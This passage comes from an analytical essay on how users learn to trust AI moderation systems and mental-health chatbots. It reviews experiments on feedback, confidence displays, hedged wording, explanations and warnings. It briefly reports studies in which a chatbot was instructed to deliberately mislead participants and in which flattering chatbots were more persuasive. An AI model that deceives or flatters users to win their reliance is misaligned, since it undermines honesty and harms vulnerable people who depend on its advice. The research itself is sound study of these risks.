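People also relied on the chatbot before they had evidence that it was accurate. In the fourth experiment, participants adopted GPT-5's answer in 83% of their first disagreements with it, compared with 50% for a human advisor. After four correct answers from GPT-5, the rate was 90%, a rise that could be due to chance. For the mixed version, it fell to 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance starts high and falls only with evidence of error. The fall is well supported, but the evidence that a good record doesn't increase reliance is weaker, because the first conversations included more correct advice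 than the last. A comparison that allowed for this showed a rise from 74% to 90%. In an older experiment, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), feedback also tended to increase reliance over time, although a bad experience reduced it.

People's opinions of the chatbot didn't always match their behavior. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice in the last conversation. In the second, people who received no feedback noticed that the helpful chatbot made fewer mistakes, but they didn't follow its advice any more often. They apparently doubted individual answers without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

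Participants also couldn't tell why the unhelpful chatbot was wrong. Even with feedback, they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), though the researchers had instructed the chatbot to mislead participants. People who suspect Meta of political bias face the same difficulty, because they can't infer a motive from the number of errors.

The experiments differ greatly from a conversation about suicide. Participants weren't there because they were in distress, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Each had all five conversations in one session, and those in the first experiment averaged just over a minute. Most participants were students at one American university, and the fourth experiment, which recruited more widely, had no group without feedback. The chatbots were also meant to persuade people, whereas a chatbot that overlooks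 a warning usually isn't arguing for anything. The exact rates therefore probably don't apply to people seeking help, but the finding that people struggle to judge a system unless they learn when it was wrong seems more likely to hold.

### How much feedback people need

People can learn a lot about a system's reliability in minutes if they get enough clear feedback. Li and Steyvers asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a moving display of dots. The display had equal numbers of each colour, so participants could use only the confidence the AI reported. They found out immediately whether each judgement was correct.

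When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. They did about as well when it was underconfident. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern. People can adjust to a system that overstates its confidence, but many can't adjust to one whose signals mean the opposite of what they expect. People might have similar trouble with a chatbot that sounds warmest when it has missed something.

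People often don't change their estimate of how accurate an AI is, even when they get feedback every time. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 rounds, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right in future. In 67.3% of rounds, their estimate didn't change.

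This looks stubborn, but some of it may be reasonable. The researchers compared people's estimates with a standard statistical rule:

new estimate = (S × starting estimate + correct answers) ÷ (S + correct answers + wrong answers)

Here S is the number of earlier observations the starting estimate counts for. Someone who starts at 70% with an S of 10 should move to about 73% after one correct answer and to about 64% after one wrong answer. If they think in round numbers, they might well stay at 70% after a correct answer. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged estimate may reflect rounding or a change too small to report.

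By the same rule, someone who learns that the system was right in five of ten cases should lower their estimate only to 60%. Few people see ten cases that clearly show whether a chatbot detected suicide risk correctly, and most see none.

### Why speakers see a biased sample

The feedback that users do get is selective. Speakers presumably recognise false alarms about themselves, rarely see misses and never see how the system treats everyone else, so they would be learning from a biased sample of its work. No study seems to have tested how this affects trust in moderation or crisis detection, so its effects can only be inferred.

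The earlier example of a classifier that screens a million users shows how the sample becomes biased.

| User | Number | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and left alone | 988,515 | An ordinary reply |
| Safe but flagged | 9,985 | A needless crisis referral |
| In danger and flagged | 1,350 | An appropriate referral |
| In danger but missed | 150 | An ordinary reply |

The 988,515 users in the first row have evidence that the system works, but they have little reason to notice it, because nothing happened. Nothing visible happens to the 150 people in the last row either, although the system missed them. Only the 9,985 people flagged by mistake see an error they can't overlook. The system is wrong about 1% of all users but about 88% of those it flags, so people who judge it only by its flags will think it much worse than people who also count the users it doesn't flag. Neither figure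 measures the share of people in danger that it catches, which is 90%.

Experience could even mislead users about whether the system is improving. If the company raised the threshold to the high setting in the earlier table, needless referrals would fall from 9,985 to about 1,000, while misses would rise from 150 to 600. Most users would notice only the drop in needless referrals, so their trust might rise even though the system had become less safe for the people who most needed it.

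In moderation, luck also makes it harder for people to learn how reliable the system is. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 0.1% of harmless posts at random, and a group of users each publish 500 harmless posts a year. About 61% of them will lose no posts, 30% will lose one and 9% will lose two or more. They will have good reason to disagree about how reliable the filter is, even though they all use the same one.

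Other people's stories don't correct the bias, because news reports and petitions tend to be about wrongful bans rather than correct decisions. Some groups also have more experience of moderation than others. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research showing that platforms moderate the content and accounts of political conservatives, transgender users and African-American users more often. Members of these groups may know a lot about how the system treats people like them but not about how it treats everyone else.

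If this inference is right, false alarms should make the people they affect trust the system too little, while unnoticed misses should let others trust too much in its ability to detect danger. One person could hold both attitudes, dismissing a chatbot's crisis referrals as oversensitive while assuming it would notice a real emergency.

Selective feedback doesn't always mislead people, though. In *Constructivist Coding*, an experiment on decision making, people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse. They used general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience, rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw. A chatbot user could similarly reason that a calm reply proves little, because the chatbot would also reply calmly if it had missed a warning sign. But that requires knowing how the system works, and many users have only folk theories about it.

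### What users say about errors they have noticed

Ryser and colleagues' study of invented facts partly tests the argument. They surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had noticed invented facts, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. When asked how these errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight decrease and 31% a large one.

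Some of the people who lost trust did so during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and was considering giving it up. They learned from the example that such errors were possible, but learned nothing new about the accuracy of the answers they had already received. This fits the idea that unnoticed errors don't reduce people's trust until someone else points them out.

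The 49% are harder to interpret. Some had been sceptical from the start, so a mistake may only have confirmed what they expected, while others may have ignored good evidence. To tell these groups apart, the researchers would have needed to know how much each person trusted the system beforehand and how often it was wrong for them. The survey also recorded self-reported trust, not behaviour. Invented facts are easier to check than a missed suicide risk, so users of crisis support probably notice an even smaller share of the errors.

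Data from real platforms show gaps in the feedback users get, but don't measure whether users' trust matches the system's accuracy. Many Reddit users surveyed by Jhaver and colleagues didn't know their posts had been removed, so they couldn't have learned anything from the removal. No published study seems to have compared users' estimates of a moderation system's accuracy with its audited accuracy.

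A platform could easily test whether users know how reliable its moderation is by asking them how many of every 100 removals are mistakes. Meta estimates that the figure for Facebook is about nine. If people who had lost a post guessed 50 and everyone else guessed two, both groups would be badly calibrated, even if the average guess was close to Meta's estimate. The platform could also ask how many of every 100 threats the system misses, but Meta would first have to estimate that figure for Facebook.

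The company's figure would need checking too. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites earlier work on how complaints understate errors because many people never appeal. It combines a minimum number of wrongful removals with a range estimated from a sample of decisions. If the minimum is above the range, there is a problem with the records or the sample. This check could expose an implausible error rate, but it wouldn't help with dangerous messages that nobody flagged.

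### Can people in distress judge the help they get?

People in distress are still the best judges of some things. The grieving woman in the invented case knows whether the chatbot understood that she was missing her brother, and a caller knows whether the helpline number worked. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot overlooked a sign of danger or left out a step that a counsellor would have taken.

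Jones and colleagues combined the data from their four experiments and estimated that when people were 50% confident in their answer, the chatbots were about as persuasive when arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one. At 90% confidence, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their thoughts are normal probably isn't 90% confident of the answer, so they may find good and bad advice equally convincing.

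People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat better at resisting persuasion, but people who considered themselves experts in the subject were not. Careful thought is probably harder for someone who is exhausted or frightened, though the experiments didn't test this. Chatbots that flattered participants in their opening message were also more likely to persuade them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause, but a person who badly needs kindness could easily mistake a chatbot's kindness for competence.

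The models that Rein and colleagues tested were much better at compassion than at de-escalating a crisis, so a user who judged the models by the warmth of their replies would overrate them as crisis support.

People's opinions of the help can also change. The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend later decided that it had been right to refer him. But even the outcome doesn't show whether the system helped, because someone who feels better a week later may have slept well, talked to a friend or had an easier week.

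Users' satisfaction with a chatbot, or their irritation at a referral, is therefore weak evidence of how well it handled a crisis. But clinicians' ratings should not replace users' opinions altogether. A clinician who reads a transcript can spot a missing safety question, but may not know that the user had already called a sister or had a good reason to fear the police.

A few weeks after a crisis conversation, researchers could ask people whether the chatbot had understood them, noticed how much danger they were in and given advice they could use. Clinicians could answer the same questions from the transcripts without seeing the users' answers. If the two groups agreed about understanding but not about danger, developers would know which kind of user feedback to rely on.

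## Interface changes meant to match trust to reliability

When people don't learn from experience how reliable a system is, its designers can try to tell them. They can display the system's confidence, have it express uncertainty in its wording, explain its answers, make people think before accepting an answer, or describe the mistakes it tends to make. Most trials of these measures used tasks with a known answer, such as trivia or guessing incomes, so that researchers could count how often people trusted a mistake.

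### Less trust or better judgement

Some interface changes make people trust every answer less, while others help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The table compares no interface change, a general warning, and a cue that tends to appear on wrong answers. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Good decisions |
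|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
| General warning | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Useful cue | 74 | 6 | 80 | 88 |

After the general warning, people accept 80% of the answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time, so their trust looks perfectly calibrated on average. Yet they make nine fewer good decisions than they did without the warning, because they reject 12 more right answers and only three more wrong ones.

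A general warning helps when the AI is wrong more often than it is right. Researchers often include far more wrong answers in trials than a real system would give, so an interface change that only lowers trust can look better in a trial than it would in use.

### Numerical confidence

A confidence display shows a number or a label, such as "85% confident" or "low confidence", next to an answer. It should work if the system is usually right when it shows high confidence and people adjust their trust accordingly.

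*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test in which 72 people guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess, then decided whether to use the AI's instead. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Participants who didn't see that number chose the AI's guess about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw it chose the AI's guess more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when its confidence was below 60%.

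The confidence score helped people tell strong predictions from weak ones, but their final answers were no more accurate. The AI was unsure about the same cases that people found hard, and people did worse than the AI at every level of confidence, so knowing that it was unsure did little to help them find a better answer.

A much larger experiment suggests that people respond only weakly to these displays. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a medicine. Some answers were wrong, including advice to water a snake plant every day. People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a sign of low confidence rated it at 3.62. That difference is small, given that the displayed percentages were 85% and 30%.

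The researchers displayed high and low confidence levels with both right and wrong answers. The experiment therefore measures how much people react to a confidence display, but not whether an accurate one would improve their judgement.

Warren and colleagues also compared types of display, such as labels, percentages and sources. The differences were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, so the researchers conclude that such displays may have limited practical impact. But this comparison averaged high and low confidence together, so any rise in trust from one would have offset a fall from the other. The displays are also meant to help people before they know whether an answer is right, so it isn't a failure that they stop mattering afterwards.

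Trust fell most when a confident answer turned out to be wrong, so the researchers suggest that cautious displays may be preferable. But a system that always understated its confidence would have the same effect as the general warning in the table.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Scores for judgements about intent would be open to more interpretations. "85% confident that this is a threat" could mean that the writer probably meant it, that most readers would feel threatened, or that moderators usually remove such posts.

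### Hedged language

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, which suits a conversation better than a percentage does. The wording strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

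"Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" are 16 points apart, although few speakers could say which is stronger. Every published percentage is a multiple of four, so each may be based on only about 25 responses.

Hedges help people choose between answers only if they appear on the doubtful ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that language models should partly imitate how people express doubt, and notes that the models are often overconfident even when their accuracy is questionable.

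Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well models' explanations convey their uncertainty to users. Participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. A randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time using the models' internal confidence, but only 59% to 60% of the time using participants' estimates, where chance is 50%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

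In a second experiment, the explanations included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's real confidence. The researchers then kept only the estimates from cases where the phrase matched that confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The analysis simulates matched wording using existing responses from older models, so a chatbot that adjusted its wording live might do better or worse. As with the income predictions, people's own answers didn't become more accurate.

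Hedges can also help by getting people to look for answers elsewhere. In an older experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most used an AI search tool that was wrong half the time. When the tool sometimes began its answers with words like "I'm not sure, but", people got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% when it never hedged. People without the tool got 74%.

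The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they didn't show which answers were wrong. Part of the gain probably came from participants trusting a poor tool less. Participants could also search the internet, and some said the hedges prompted them to check the answers. But users can't look up whether a chatbot has missed a danger sign.

### Explanations that can increase overtrust

An explanation should let people spot bad reasoning. If a moderation system shows that it removed a post because of the word "kill", the writer can see that the system did not account for the joke.

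People may not examine the reasoning an AI gives. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that checking every explanation takes effort, so people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues fit this. Long explanations made people more confident in an answer than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a hedged answer with no explanation, but the added length didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

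However, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no evidence that adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised confidence. Zhang and colleagues tried bar charts showing how each fact about a person affected the income prediction, and found no effect on when people trusted the AI. Only nine people saw the charts, so the test could have missed either a useful or a harmful effect.

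These participants were judging facts they didn't know. Someone whose post was removed knows what they meant by it, so they are better able to notice when an explanation is wrong.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three with 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to click to see the suggestion, and a third group had to wait 30 seconds for it.

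When the AI was wrong, people using designs that forced them to reflect identified the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forced reflection recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, people's performance was 57% with forced reflection and 56% without it. If people did much better when the AI was wrong but about the same overall, they probably did somewhat worse when it was right. Some of the benefit may have come from a general reluctance to follow the AI. People also tended to like and trust a design less when they did better with it on the AI's mistakes. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped other people.

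A newer trial is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted mistake. A plan is meant to let users check that the AI has understood what they want. Before giving their final feedback, participants either identified the assumptions behind the plan, considered what would happen if an important step changed, did both or did neither.

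People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered changes accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no extra step. The researchers conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". But in their adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with people who did neither exercise. Until someone resolves this conflict, the trial is poor evidence for adding such questions to a product.

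### Statements of the system's limits

Designers can tell users about a system's weaknesses before they start using it. In their skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues varied the introduction participants received before judging the AI. The fullest version included a confident example, an unconfident example, and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. The shortest had no examples.

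The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. Compared with the shortest introduction, it changed how closely people's trust in each case matched the AI's performance, but only on three of six performance measures. It had no reliable effect on overall trust in the system once the analysis allowed for differences between participants. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

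The researchers emphasise that the set of cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and performance, while the introduction added about 3%. The set's effect comes partly from how the gap is calculated. Someone who rated every case at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated if the AI was right in 70% of their cases and badly calibrated if it was right in 50%, without having noticed any difference. The set accounted for about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction added about 5%.

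The warning that the AI could be fragile was also too general for people to tell which of the 15 predictions would have changed if someone had rotated the photograph. A warning about an AI's limits is more likely to improve judgement if it names a kind of case people can recognise, such as a quoted threat.

### What would suit a moderation notice

None of these trials tested moderation. The closest evidence on moderation is the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, but it used only easy cases, so it can't show whether giving reasons helps people recognise a mistake.

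A notice based on the more promising results might read: "Our system classified this post as a threat and removed it. About nine in ten removals of this kind are correct. The system's most common mistake is to treat a joke or quotation as a threat. If that happened here, you can tell us what you meant."

The sentence about jokes and quotations is probably more useful than the number. Someone who was joking already knows the removal was a mistake, and "nine in ten" may only convince them that nobody will believe them. They learn from the sentence that the company knows about this kind of error, and what to say in an appeal.

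It could also encourage appeals mainly from people whose posts were wrongly removed. In the earlier example of a platform that removed a million posts, 18,000 people appealed against wrongful removals and 27,300 against correct ones. If the notice doubled appeals only in the first group, reviewers would restore another 14,400 harmless posts. A vague admission that "our systems sometimes make mistakes" might double appeals in both groups. Reviewers would then restore the same posts but also have to read another 27,300 appeals from people who had broken a rule.

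The company would have to measure its precision separately for each rule and language, and people making real threats could learn to present them as jokes or quotations.

Confidence scores for individual posts are better suited to human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these scores may improve decisions when the person knows things the AI doesn't, and a reviewer can often read the surrounding thread or recognise a local saying. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the score, as in one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested. This takes longer, so a platform might reserve it for account bans and other serious penalties.

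### What would suit a person in crisis

Trials of these measures in mental health support seem to be rare, and much of the available literature is advice. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) recommends making clear which situations a chatbot can handle and how uncertain it is. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns a chatbot for community health workers, recommends that a chatbot admitting uncertainty also suggest a safe next step, such as asking a supervisor. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither paper shows that following them would help a suicidal person judge a chatbot more accurately.

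Showing users a probability could do harm here. Telling the grieving woman in the invented case that she has a 12% chance of being suicidal would be upsetting and useless. Telling people they are almost certainly safe would be worse. In the earlier example of a classifier that screens a million users, 988,665 people receive no flag, and 150 of them are in danger. The system could truthfully tell everyone in this group, including those 150, that it was more than 99.9% sure they were safe.

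A percentage showing a chatbot's accuracy may also have little to do with why people trust it, since they may be using it for company. *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025) found that people with severe social anxiety put emotional trust first, which came from the chatbot's apparent empathy and lack of judgement. Emotional trust doesn't always extend to facts. In *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots for people recovering from eating disorders, some participants valued a chatbot that spoke as a recovered peer for its emotional support, but considered a neutral one more reliable.

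A clarifying question seems a more promising way to express doubt, since it requires no arithmetic. But it won't help when the chatbot misses a sign of danger, because nothing will prompt the question. For those cases, users need a standing warning, ideally before they confide anything: "I can miss signs that you're in danger, even when I seem to understand. If you might act on suicidal thoughts, please contact a person too." Like other general warnings, this also lowers trust in good replies. That matters less if it only discourages people from treating a calm reply as proof of safety, and doesn't put them off talking. It is not known whether people in distress would take it that way. Making them wait 30 seconds or complete an exercise about assumptions would be a bad idea, whatever the trials found about meals and essays.

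### Should users have to do this work?

One could object that companies should make their systems reliable instead of expecting users to judge when to trust them. Bus passengers don't have to estimate the chance that the brakes will fail. A warning costs a company very little and lets it blame the user for believing a bad answer, and the people with the most to lose are often the least able to act on it. The trial by Warren and colleagues gives the objection some support, because showing signs of confidence had little effect on trust compared with telling people whether the chatbot was right. Among people who saw a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale when they learned that the chatbot was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned it was wrong.

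Someone using a chatbot today must decide how much to disclose and whether to believe the reply. Better engineering can't remove every error, since the same sentence can be a joke from one person and a threat from another. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that worries about reliability were the strongest barrier to using generative AI for mental health help, ahead of privacy and stigma. It argues that people need to be able to see what the tool can and can't do, in addition to getting better answers.

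This reply justifies informing users, but not making them do the company's job. An accurate display depends on accurate measurements, so a company that doesn't know how often its chatbot misses danger can't tell users either. It would have to do much of the work needed to meet the objection before it could show them anything accurate.
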